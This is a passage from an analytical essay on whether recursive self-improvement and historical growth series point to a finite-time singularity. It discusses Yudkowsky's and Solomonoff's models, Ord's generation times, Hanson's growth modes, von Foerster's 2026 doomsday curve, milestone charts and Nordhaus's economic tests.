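The guarantees return if the check measures performance over a fixed amount of running time and considers a fixed number of proposals, because it can then try them all. However, they apply only to the measured score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of changes in which the measured score rises at every step while the true score falls. Suppose a program has 10,000 tasks and the check covers 100 of them. Each new version can do one more of the tested tasks and two fewer of the others. After 20 versions, the program can do 20 more of the tested tasks but 20 fewer tasks overall. At every step there would have been evidence that the new version was better, and someone would have to measure performance on the other 9,900 tasks to discover the decline.

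## Growth models: when a series of transitions has a limit

The cumulative reading requires a series of transitions to come to an end, even if it has infinitely many members. The proofs about prediction give no reason to expect an end, but some models of growth do. In these models, machines improve machines, each improvement takes less time than the one before, and infinitely many improvements fit into a few years.

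### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Yudkowsky made the argument on the Extropians list in 1996, in a few lines that Hanson (1996) quotes in a reply. Computing power doubles every two years, and Yudkowsky took this to mean two years of work as the researchers experience it. Once the researchers are computers, each doubling makes them think twice as fast. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, and computing power "goes to infinity" four years after machines reach human equivalence.

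The total is finite because the intervals form a geometric series. If the first step takes *t* years and each later step takes *r* times as long as the one before, the first *n* steps take

*t* + *tr* + *tr*² + … + *tr*ⁿ⁻¹ = *t*(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*).

If *r* is less than 1, *r*ⁿ shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and the total approaches *t*/(1 − *r*). Yudkowsky's figures, *t* = 2 and *r* = 1/2, give 4 years. With the same *t* and *r* = 0.9, the total would be 20 years.

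Hanson replied that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that smartness doubles every two subjective years. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) notes in *The Singularity* that Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends.

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a more careful version eleven years earlier. Later writers often credit him with the halving series, but his equations are different. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a community of computer scientists made up partly of machines. Let *c* be its size, with the human community counting as 1, let *x* be the computing power a dollar buys, and let *R* be the rate of spending on machines. Then

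d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

The first equation means that money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper, and the second means that the cost of computing falls faster when there are more researchers. Solomonoff set *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost every four years. If a year's spending at the original price buys machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), *c* reaches infinity after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51 years.

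Solomonoff did not expect an infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually indicates that the equations stop being valid as one approaches it. He forecast that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. Even that forecast requires the equations to hold through a very large improvement in computing. By the time *c* reaches 100, about six weeks before the infinity, a dollar has to buy nearly 9,000 times as much computing as at the start. At the old pace, it would have bought less than seven times as much after 11 years.

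A series of transitions can have no limit even if each interval is shorter than the last. Suppose the first step takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The third and fourth steps together take more than half a year (1/3 + 1/4), and so do the next four, the next eight, and so on. The total 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … therefore grows without bound. The millionth step would last about half a minute and end about 14 years after the start, but there is no date by which all the steps would be over.

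The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time needed to go once round the feedback loop the *generation time*. He proves that ability becomes infinite at a finite date only if the generation times have a finite sum and the gains in ability have an infinite one. Meeting one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other. In one of his examples, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability *A* by 2ᴬ. Ability then grows extremely fast but is finite at every date. In another, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years and adds only 1/*n* to ability, yet ability becomes infinite after about a century.

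### What the equation gives after the limit

Economists usually ignore the separate steps and treat growth as continuous. If *x* measures ability, and *k* and *e* are constants, a common model is

d*x*/d*t* = *kx*¹⁺ᵉ.

When *e* = 0, *x* grows by the same percentage each year. It doubles every (ln 2)/*k* years forever and is always finite. When *e* is greater than 0, the percentage rises as *x* rises. Dividing both sides by *x*¹⁺ᵉ and integrating from a starting value *x*₀ gives

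1/*x*₀ᵉ − 1/*x*ᵉ = *ekt*.

As *x* grows without bound, 1/*x*ᵉ falls to zero, so *x* becomes infinite at time

*t*\* = 1/(*ekx*₀ᵉ).

For example, if *e* = 1, *k* = 1/4 and *x*₀ = 1, then *x* = 1/(1 − *t*/4). So *x* is 2 after two years, 4 after three, 8 after three and a half, and infinite after four, exactly as in Yudkowsky's series. In general, each doubling takes 2⁻ᵉ times as long as the one before, so *r* = 2⁻ᵉ in the geometric model. Even a tiny *e* gives a limit. If *e* = 0.01, with the same *k* and *x*₀, the limit comes after 400 years.

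The formula 1/(1 − *t*/4) gives −4 in year five, but this value is meaningless. The equation describes how *x* changes from one moment to the next, so it can only be followed until *x* becomes infinite, and it cannot describe any stage after that.

In 1954 the philosopher James Thomson imagined a lamp that someone switches on for a minute, off for half a minute, on for a quarter, and so on. After two minutes they have pressed the switch infinitely many times. Is the lamp on or off? Thomson thought that either answer led to a contradiction, so nobody could complete such a series. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that there is no contradiction, because the description covers only the moments before the two minutes are up and doesn't determine the lamp's state afterwards. Similarly, a description of every transition in an infinite series doesn't determine what follows the series,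 so someone who expects a supersingularity after it needs another reason.

An infinity can also result from the choice of scale. Suppose a machine fails at 10% of its tasks, and this share falls steadily to zero over four years. On average it gets through 10 tasks per failure at the start, 20 after two years and 40 after three. The number becomes infinite after four, so its graph has the same shape as Yudkowsky's. But the machine has only stopped failing at those tasks, and it still completes them all in year five. Ord, who uses a similar example, compares this to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when they measure the same thing differently.

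Very rapid growth doesn't have to have a limit either. In the *Singularity is Near Appendix*, Kurzweil's equations make the world's knowledge grow as a double exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Knowledge is still finite at every date, so the equations contain no singularity, although Kurzweil is the writer most closely associated with the idea. Ord quotes him as finding it hard to see how infinite knowledge could come from a finite world.

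### Speed and intelligence together

Chalmers adds intelligence to the speed argument. He supposes that within two subjective years, a greater-than-human machine can build another that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that this can continue indefinitely. Within four objective years, the process would produce infinitely many generations, and both speed and intelligence would pass every finite level. He writes that this process would "truly deserve the name" singularity.

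In this example, the growth in intelligence comes extremely late. After *n* generations, speed has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ and intelligence by 1.1ⁿ. After seven generations, eleven days before the limit, the machines are 128 times as fast as at the start but not quite twice as intelligent. Chalmers suggests 100 times human intelligence as a possible mark of superintelligence. Machines that began at about the human level would need 49 generations to reach it, which would happen less than a quarter of a microsecond before the limit.

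Chalmers concedes that physics rules out the infinity. Even under classical physics, a finite supply of energy would prevent it. He still thinks that speed and intelligence might reach the limits set by physics, and that human brains are unlikely to be near those limits.

Removing the infinity from the model may make little practical difference. If no generation can take less than a day, the intervals stop shrinking after the tenth generation and nothing ever becomes infinite. But the machines reach 100 times human intelligence only about five weeks later than they would without this minimum. If the minimum is three months, they take 15 years instead of four. People living through the change would care much more about the length of the shortest generation than about whether the series has a limit.

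The argument also relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In his example of how this could fail, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to only about 21%, however many generations there are. If each generation were still twice as fast as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years, so the series would have a limit, but the resulting mind would be only about a fifth more intelligent than the first.

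### When the easy improvements run out

Hanson made a more general objection in his 1998 comments on Vinge. He described an engineer who redesigns itself to be 1% smarter, then uses the extra intelligence to do it again. If each further 1% is as hard to gain as the last, the engineer's intelligence can become infinite in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as the engineer gets better at it.

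This objection changes *r*. If each generation works *s* times as fast as the last on a task that is *d* times as hard, then *r* = *d*/*s*. With Yudkowsky's first interval of two years and a doubling of speed each time (*s* = 2), the results are:

| Difficulty of each step, compared with the last | *r* | Time to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as hard | 0.75 | 8 years |
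| 1.9 times as hard | 0.95 | 40 years |
| Twice as hard | 1 | None: every step takes two years |
| 2.2 times as hard | 1.1 | None: each step takes longer than the last |

Some of Hanson's evidence shows only that improvement gets harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. To remove the limit, difficulty has to grow at least as fast as ability. His best example of this is the computer industry, where better tools had made engineers much more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. This suggests that *r* is close to 1, although people were still doing part of the engineering.

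Economists express the same idea with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation is

d*A*/d*t* = *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

The number λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The number β is greater than 0, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows. But if the researchers are programs, and *A* measures how efficiently they run, a fixed set of computers supports a number of researchers proportional to *A*. The exponent of *A* becomes 1 + λ − β, so *e* = λ − β. Progress accelerates towards a limit if λ is greater than β.

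The ratio λ/β, known as the *returns* to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done doubles. Hanson's objection can therefore be tested by measuring whether returns are above or below 1.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Recent work focuses on software because improving it does not require new factories. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. This definition does not require growth to become infinite, but most of the formal models still use the condition under which it would.

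Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a software explosion requires AI to become able to do a larger share of research tasks, which he calls capability, and to do more of that work with the same computers, which he calls efficiency. If AI can do nine tenths of the tasks and no task can replace another, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining tenth, but research goes at most ten times as fast, however efficient the AI becomes. Gains in capability alone can't sustain the explosion either, because they spread a fixed number of computers over more and more tasks.

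Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck. He gets the efficiency figure by comparing the growth in AI's efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth in leading laboratories' research staff, about 2.4-fold. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

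A return of 1.07 is only just explosive. If efficiency remains the bottleneck, each doubling of the total research done takes 2^(1−1.07), or about 0.95, times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the limit is 21 years away, and the tenth doubling takes nearly eight months. Tadepalli's 95% interval for the return runs from 0.45 to 2.52. At 2.52, the limit comes after about a year and a half, while at 0.45 each doubling takes 46% longer than the last and there is no limit.

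Estimates for other kinds of software also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli lists central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the current strength of the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of AI ability. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The paper's rough estimate for the period since coding agents arrived is 9%, which is too low, although the figure seemed to be rising. The strength of the loop can also change over time, so an acceleration may be temporary.

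A shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent an intelligence explosion even if AI researchers were plentiful. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that this depends on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If labour is a poor substitute, a fixed stock of computers caps research, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require conditions so favourable that a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one. Cunningham and colleagues report that the history of software does not show such conditions. Tadepalli's model omits this bottleneck, which is a reason to think his 49% is too high.

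None of these measurements could establish that a limit lies ahead. Ord points out that whether *x* becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of growth, since fast growth later can make up for slow growth now, and slow growth later can offset fast growth now. Even if the monthly growth rate went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by the same amount each month forever, *x* would never become infinite.

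### Physical limits

The laws of physics eventually stop every version of the series. Lloyd's bound of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second for a kilogram of matter is the highest limit, since it assumes a computer that turns all its mass into energy and runs at hundreds of millions of degrees. A one-kilogram machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading AI chip in the mid-2020s, is about 119 doublings below it. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* puts the human brain at around 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so Chalmers has good reason to think that brains are far from the limit.

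Energy is a tighter constraint. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for some 10⁴⁷ erasures a second. Colder computers, or ones that avoid erasing information, could do more. The Sun's output is about 10¹⁴ times the electricity people generate, so a civilisation with one star could double its power supply about 47 times, or about 16 times if it used only the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

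The speed of light would limit Yudkowsky's schedule before Lloyd's bound did. After 61 doublings, the next one would have to take less time than light needs to cross a chip one centimetre wide. Manufacturing would limit the schedule much sooner, because making an advanced chip takes about three months, the length of the fourth interval in the series.

Ord considers a minimum generation time very likely. An AI can improve the program that gives it tools and instructions in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and designing the next type of machine for printing chips can take decades. The quickest loops would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. He describes a plausible explosion in four phases:

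1. Human researchers produce exponential growth.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation times fall, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
4. Ability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

In this account, the series of improvements ends in a plateau, and the last improvements are the smallest. This does not fit the cumulative reading, which requires the series to end in a new kind of break.

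### One explosion or several

*Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve AI software, design better chips, or produce more chips by automating the whole of chip production. Forethought gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself, about 65% for chip technology, and 80% for chip production. It considers acceleration even more likely when all three work together. These estimates are judgements supported by qualitative explanations.

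The loops that Forethought trusts most are also the slowest, because they involve laboratories, factories and power stations. AI progress might therefore come in three bursts, with slower growth in between. Software would improve until it got nearly all it could out of existing chips, then better chips would allow a second acceleration, and industrial growth would bring a third.

It would be odd, however, to call these three singularities. A second singularity has to take posthumans by surprise, and people can already name all three loops and roughly calculate where they must end. The superintelligences from the first burst would understand the next two far better than we do. Much of what the later loops produced would also be more copies of existing minds, running faster. Ord similarly argues that the economic models, because they measure efficiency, describe an explosion in the supply of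 labour rather than in intelligence, which nobody has yet properly modelled.

The bursts might not be separate. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which automating all software research and just 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Progress in each field speeds up the others, and the extra output pays for more research. Trammell and Korinek, who review the economics of AI that can do essentially all work, find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research alone might not. A software burst could therefore die out, and the only singularity could come later, when production is automated.

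The growth models allow for a second singularity if the first explosion stops short of what is possible. Ord lists several ceilings below the limits of intelligence, including the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do. Minds could stay at such a ceiling for a long time and then discover a different way of building minds. If they could not foresee what the new method would produce, the explosion that followed would be a singularity for them, as the repeated reading requires. But the equations take the method of building minds as given, so we cannot use them to work out whether a better one exists or how often this could happen.

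## Historical series: past transitions and the dates drawn from them

History might show how often a civilisation finds a new way of growing. If the world economy has already jumped to a much faster rate of growth several times, superintelligence could bring one more jump in a series, with others to follow. Some writers have used the shrinking intervals between past changes to calculate when the series must end. One of their dates, 13 November 2026, has passed.

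### Hunting, farming and industry

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) described economic history as a succession of growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly steady rate before jumping to a faster one. It used 54 estimates of world product, the value of everything people produce, from two million BC to the end of the twentieth century. Only two were for dates before 10,000 BC. Economists have direct estimates only for the last century or two. For earlier periods, Brad De Long had inferred world product from population, because income per head had changed little for most of history.

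Hanson supposed that a new mode grows at its own steady rate from the start, but is at first too small to affect the total. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* the output of the new one, total output is

(*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*).

When *a* = 1, the two outputs add up. The larger *a* is, the sharper the changeover. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other. This fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best single curve that rises to infinity. That curve reaches infinity in 2004.

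| Mode | Doubling time | Growth in world product due to the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | Not applicable | Unknown |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 8.9 doublings | About 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 doublings | About 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | More than 9.2 doublings | About 140-fold |

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of these three factors, the economy will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. In Hanson's example, a mode with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks first becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He admitted that this sounds fantastic, but pointed out that a correct forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand.

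The three estimates agree closely, but they rest on very few cases. The world economy has changed mode only twice. The third speed-up compares the growth of the hunting economy with the growth of the largest animal brains, which is not economic output. The agreement also depends on the formula. Hanson also tried a sum of four exponential curves, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8%. That version needs an extra mode between farming and industry, with a doubling time of 58 years, and its speed-ups vary from about 4-fold to nearly 300-fold. The next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years.

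Hanson's preferred fit also implies that industry's output would overtake that of the older modes in 2020, with the whole economy by then growing at about 5.5% a year and still speeding up. The world economy grew by roughly 3% to 4% a year in the decade before 2020, so even the industrial mode has not reached the growth rate that the fit gives it.

The date of the next transition is even less certain. If industry had produced only as much growth as hunting or farming did, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting gave 2067, 2072, 2075 and 2120. Hanson's *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998) used a different model, in which the preference for spending now over investing holds growth back until returns are high enough. In that model, historical trends pointed to a faster mode in roughly a century and a half. In another version of his paper on growth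 modes, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time of days within the next century.

### How long the next modes would last

Suppose the pattern did continue, with each new mode growing 150 times as fast as the last and lasting for nine doublings. The next mode, with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks, would last about five months. The mode after it would double the economy every two and a half hours and last about a day, and the one after that would last about nine minutes. Infinitely many modes would fit into about five months and a day, as the cumulative reading requires, and the series would then be over.

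Hanson called it "quite unreasonable" to expect an infinite series of modes, and asked only whether there might be one more. Even if the next mode had a doubling time of two years and lasted for 20 doublings, it would be over in 40 years. He thought growth would very probably reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades of the next transition. His data therefore suggest, at most, a short series of modes.

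His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a world run by "ems", copies of human brains in computers. He expected their economy to double about once a month, and suggested that their age might last only a year or two before something else followed. This roughly fits the earlier modes, since ten doublings at one a month take less than a year.

Hanson took a typical em to run about a thousand times as fast as a human brain, so it would experience a year as a thousand years. An economy that doubled every month would seem to the em to double every 83 years, more slowly than ours does to us. Even a year or two of warning of a second singularity would give it centuries to study what was coming. A transition that looks sudden to humans might therefore not surprise the ems living through it.

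### The population curve that ended in 2026

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal *Science*. Biologists usually assume that crowding slows the growth of a population, because animals compete for food and mates. Von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that humans might be different, because people who can communicate can also cooperate against nature. The more people there were, the faster each of them could add to the population. They used the equation

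d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*),

where *N* is the number of people, *t* is the date, and *a*₀ and *k* are constants. This is the type of equation that reaches infinity at a finite date. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and got

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99.

The exponent is so close to 1 that the population doubles each time the time left before the date halves. The typical error was about 7% across two thousand years. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated that, using the evidence of their own times, Charlemagne could have estimated the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30.

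The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the exact day was a joke. In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gave an error of five and a half years either way. Von Foerster didn't mean the infinite population literally either. According to *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* (Rocha, 2026), he expected society or nature to keep the population within bounds, and his paper discusses a "peoplo-stat", a sort of thermostat for population.

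The curve predicted world population well for more than thirty years. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was above the curve in 1994, halfway to doomsday. This was because the population grew faster in the 1960s than the equation required. According to StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2025), which uses United Nations data, growth peaked at 2.28% in 1963, whereas the equation gives about 1.6% for that year.

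After that, growth slowed instead of accelerating as the curve predicted. The curve gave about 18 billion people for November 2016, more than twice the real number, and 179 billion for a year before doomsday. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) reports a United Nations projection of 8.30 billion for 1 July 2026, with growth of 0.83% a year. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of 8.2 billion. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, followed by a slight fall.

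The curve would have become biologically impossible well before its limit. If a quarter of all people were women of childbearing age and each had a baby every year, the population could grow by at most 25% a year. The equation required growth above that rate from the end of 2022 onward.

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) explains why the acceleration stopped. For most of the last 10,000 years, higher output allowed more people to live, and more people raised output further. In the late nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children as incomes rose, so extra output no longer led to more workers. Capital and technology could not keep growth accelerating by themselves. Machines that do the work of people could restore the feedback between output and labor, because a richer economy can build more of them. The failure of the 1960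 curve therefore doesn't rule out another acceleration, but it means that a limit date has no predictive value once the process behind the curve has changed.

### Why the limit dates move

Limit dates also depend on the period of history used to calculate them. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the population data from 10,000 BC to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, then gradually accelerated, and followed a curve like von Foerster's only from about 1700. The curve fitted to the data from then on has its limit in 2030. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolates economic growth from several periods. Data from AD 0 to 500 give a limit between 1700 and 2000, data from 500 to 1000 give one around 2100, and data from 1300 to 1950 give one in the later twentieth century.

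The dates vary because they depend mostly on the growth rate at the end of the data, and they are no more reliable than the assumption that growth will not slow. If *k* is exactly 1 in the population equation, the growth rate is 1/(*t*₀ − *t*), where *t*₀ is the limit date. The number of years until the limit is therefore 1 divided by the current growth rate. Growth of 1.5% a year in 1960 puts the limit 67 years ahead, in 2027. The peak rate of 2.28% in 1963 puts it in 2007, and the 2026 rate of 0.83% puts it in about 2147.

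### Milestones from the Big Bang to the internet

Lists of milestones extend the argument beyond population and the economy. In 2002 the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis combined more than a dozen timelines, from encyclopedias, museums and individual scientists, into 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. Ray Kurzweil used Modis's list and others in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, with both axes logarithmic. The points fell close to a straight line, which Kurzweil took as evidence that evolution and technology had been accelerating in one continuous process.

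The Russian physicist Alexander Panov made a similar list of about twenty transitions, beginning with the origin of life some four billion years ago. He fitted the formula

*t*ₙ = *t*\* − *T*/αⁿ,

where *t*ₙ is the date of the *n*th transition, *t*\* is the limit and *T* is the time from the first transition to the limit. He found α to be about 2.67, so each transition leaves a little over a third of the time that the previous one left. After 19 such steps, four billion years shrink to about 30. Panov's limit came out at around 2004.

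In 2018 the historian and sociologist Andrey Korotayev reanalysed both lists. He found that the rate of milestones rises in inverse proportion to the time left before a limiting date, much as population does in von Foerster's equation. That date was 2029 for the list that Modis and Kurzweil used and 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev read the date as an inflection point and did not expect anything to become infinite.

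Modis also disagreed with Kurzweil about what comes next. He fitted an S-shaped curve to the milestones and concluded that the rate of change was close to its peak, so future milestones would be further apart. The last few milestones on his list give this some support. They fall roughly 225, 100, 50 and 5 years before 2000, at intervals of 125, 50 and 45 years. The same list can support a singularity, a turning point or a slowdown, depending on the curve fitted to it.

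A more basic objection is that people remember recent events in more detail. The biologist PZ Myers accused Kurzweil of choosing events to fit the line, and the writer Kevin Kelly argued that such a chart would make a singularity look near whenever someone drew it. Part of the pattern is built into the chart, because the gap between one event and the next can't be longer than the time from the first event to the present. But evenly spaced events would produce a horizontal line, so the slope must come either from real acceleration or from dividing the recent past more finely.

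Dividing recent history more finely can easily produce the slope by itself. A European writer in 1500 might have chosen the death of Christ, the rise of Islam, the First Crusade, the Black Death, the printing press and Columbus's first voyage as the turning points of history. The intervals between them are about 590, 470, 250, 100 and 40 years. If the intervals kept getting shorter at the latest rate, they would shrink to zero in the early 1520s.

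The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber made his own list in 2006, in which the time remaining until about 2040 halves at each milestone. He suggested that the pattern might come from the way people store memories. If they give equal space to the last ten years, the ten before that, the twenty before that and the forty before that, history will always seem to speed up as it nears the present.

Modis tried to make the selection less arbitrary by defining a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important, which means that a milestone followed by half as long a gap must have added twice as much complexity. The rise in complexity is therefore derived from the dates, and nobody has measured it separately.

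The pattern also depends on how events are grouped. One milestone on Modis's list includes the transistor, nuclear energy, the structure of DNA and the Second World War. Someone who counted these separately would find a burst of change in the middle of the twentieth century, followed by a long pause. Hanson's estimates of world product show the acceleration without relying on a list of great events. But the milestones are poor evidence for a particular limit date, and even poorer evidence that anything lies beyond it.

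One series drawn from history has already reached its last stage. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, assumes that six "hard steps", each very unlikely, had to happen before modern growth could begin. He dates the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1700 and compares the growth that followed to a cancer, which also develops after several rare changes. On this view, industry began "a terminal phase of human existence". The number six is an assumption, as was Hanson's choice of three economic modes.

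### Nordhaus's tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked in current data for signs of an approaching singularity instead of extrapolating from the distant past. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) defines a singularity as a time when the economy grows by more than 20% a year. Cheap computing can't cause this by itself, since production also needs labour, energy and materials. Its effect on growth depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily one input can replace another as their relative prices change. If the elasticity is below 1, the scarce inputs limit growth however good computers become. If it is above 1, computers take over a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because computers also help to produce more computers.

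In one simulation, Nordhaus kept the labour force constant, let capital become 10% more productive each year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth rose sharply after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, even though workers' share of total income fell towards zero.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to the United States. He found that four were negative or ambiguous and two were weakly positive, and concluded that the singularity was "not near". The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of the tests and updates the results monthly. The table compares Nordhaus's results with the lab's results of 1 July 2026.

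| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus | Stanford Digital Economy Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | Dropped: hard to measure consistently |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, about 100 years away | Strong evidence |
| Capital is growing faster than output | Negative | Dropped: could go either way |
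| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive, over 100 years away | Mild evidence on two measures, strong on a third |
| Official statistics are missing large gains | Negative | Dropped for now: no regular data |

Nordhaus got his figure of a hundred years by extending recent trends. Growth in his simulation became dramatic once about 80% of income went to the owners of capital. Capital's share had been rising by nearly half a percentage point a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100. This is a weak way to date a singularity, because it assumes steady trends when the hypothesis is that they will accelerate.

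The Stanford tracker also includes output, interest rates and energy use, which brings it to 12 indicators. Two count as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and the lab sees "no decisive evidence" overall. The lab estimates how much each indicator would vary by chance if it had stayed around its 2010 level. It counts a value in the top 5% of that range as strong evidence and one in the next 15% as mild. Six of the 12 reached at least the mild category, compared with the two or three expected by chance alone. But many of the indicators move together, and both of the strong ones, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, have been rising since long before modern AI.

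Productivity is the most disputed indicator. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that American productivity growth doubled in 2025 as businesses began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* instead attributes the increase to working hours growing more slowly while output grew at about its old pace, which can happen when firms shed surplus labour after a disruption. It adds that capital investment had also slowed, which would be unusual during a technological boom.

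If a singularity means the arrival of a new kind of mind, even perfect economic indicators could miss it, because they measure economic effects. A superintelligence might exist for months before it changed national output, since firms would need time to reorganize to use it.

### Forecasting growth without foreseeing events

The historical series support a modest form of the claim that transitions repeat. Growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry, and nothing in the data suggests it couldn't do so a third time. But both changes happened among people with much the same brains as ours. Neither involved a mind that exceeded its makers, so these transitions cannot show that posthumans would build successors they couldn't understand.

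Growth data also don't measure how well people could foresee the future. Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to figures up to 1900 and then forecasting the next hundred years. The sum of four exponential curves predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it grew 37-fold. Hanson chose the form of the model with hindsight, and his preferred version predicted only a 22-fold rise. Still, an economist using the more accurate model in 1900 would have predicted the size of the economy closely without foreseeing antibiotics, television, nuclear weapons or the two world wars that would interrupt its growth.

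Even explosive growth can be foreseeable. In Nordhaus's simulation, anyone can calculate from the starting figures when growth will take off. But sometimes existing models fail when the growth mode changes. In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outrun the food supply and so keeps most people poor. This described the previous few thousand years fairly well, but it became a bad guide to industrial countries within a few generations. Because Malthus wrote before the change was complete, we can compare his model with what happened next. Nobody left a comparable forecast from the beginning of farming, so although we know from the economic record that growth accelerated then, we don't know whether the first farmers were surprised by the results.

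## What happens when people follow systems stronger than themselves

We have no posthumans to study, but people already deal with systems that are better than they are at particular tasks. Programs outplay every human at chess and Go, and in 2026 an AI model settled a question in computer science that specialists had failed to answer for decades. These cases are the closest we have to a test of whether a weaker mind can understand a stronger one.

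People could understand a machine's chess move in several senses. They could *check* that it is good, *explain* why it is good (preferably in a way that helps someone find similar moves in other positions), or *foresee* it by naming it before the machine plays it. A singularity is a failure to foresee, whereas the dispute about levels of understanding concerns whether people could ever explain what a greater mind does.

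### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

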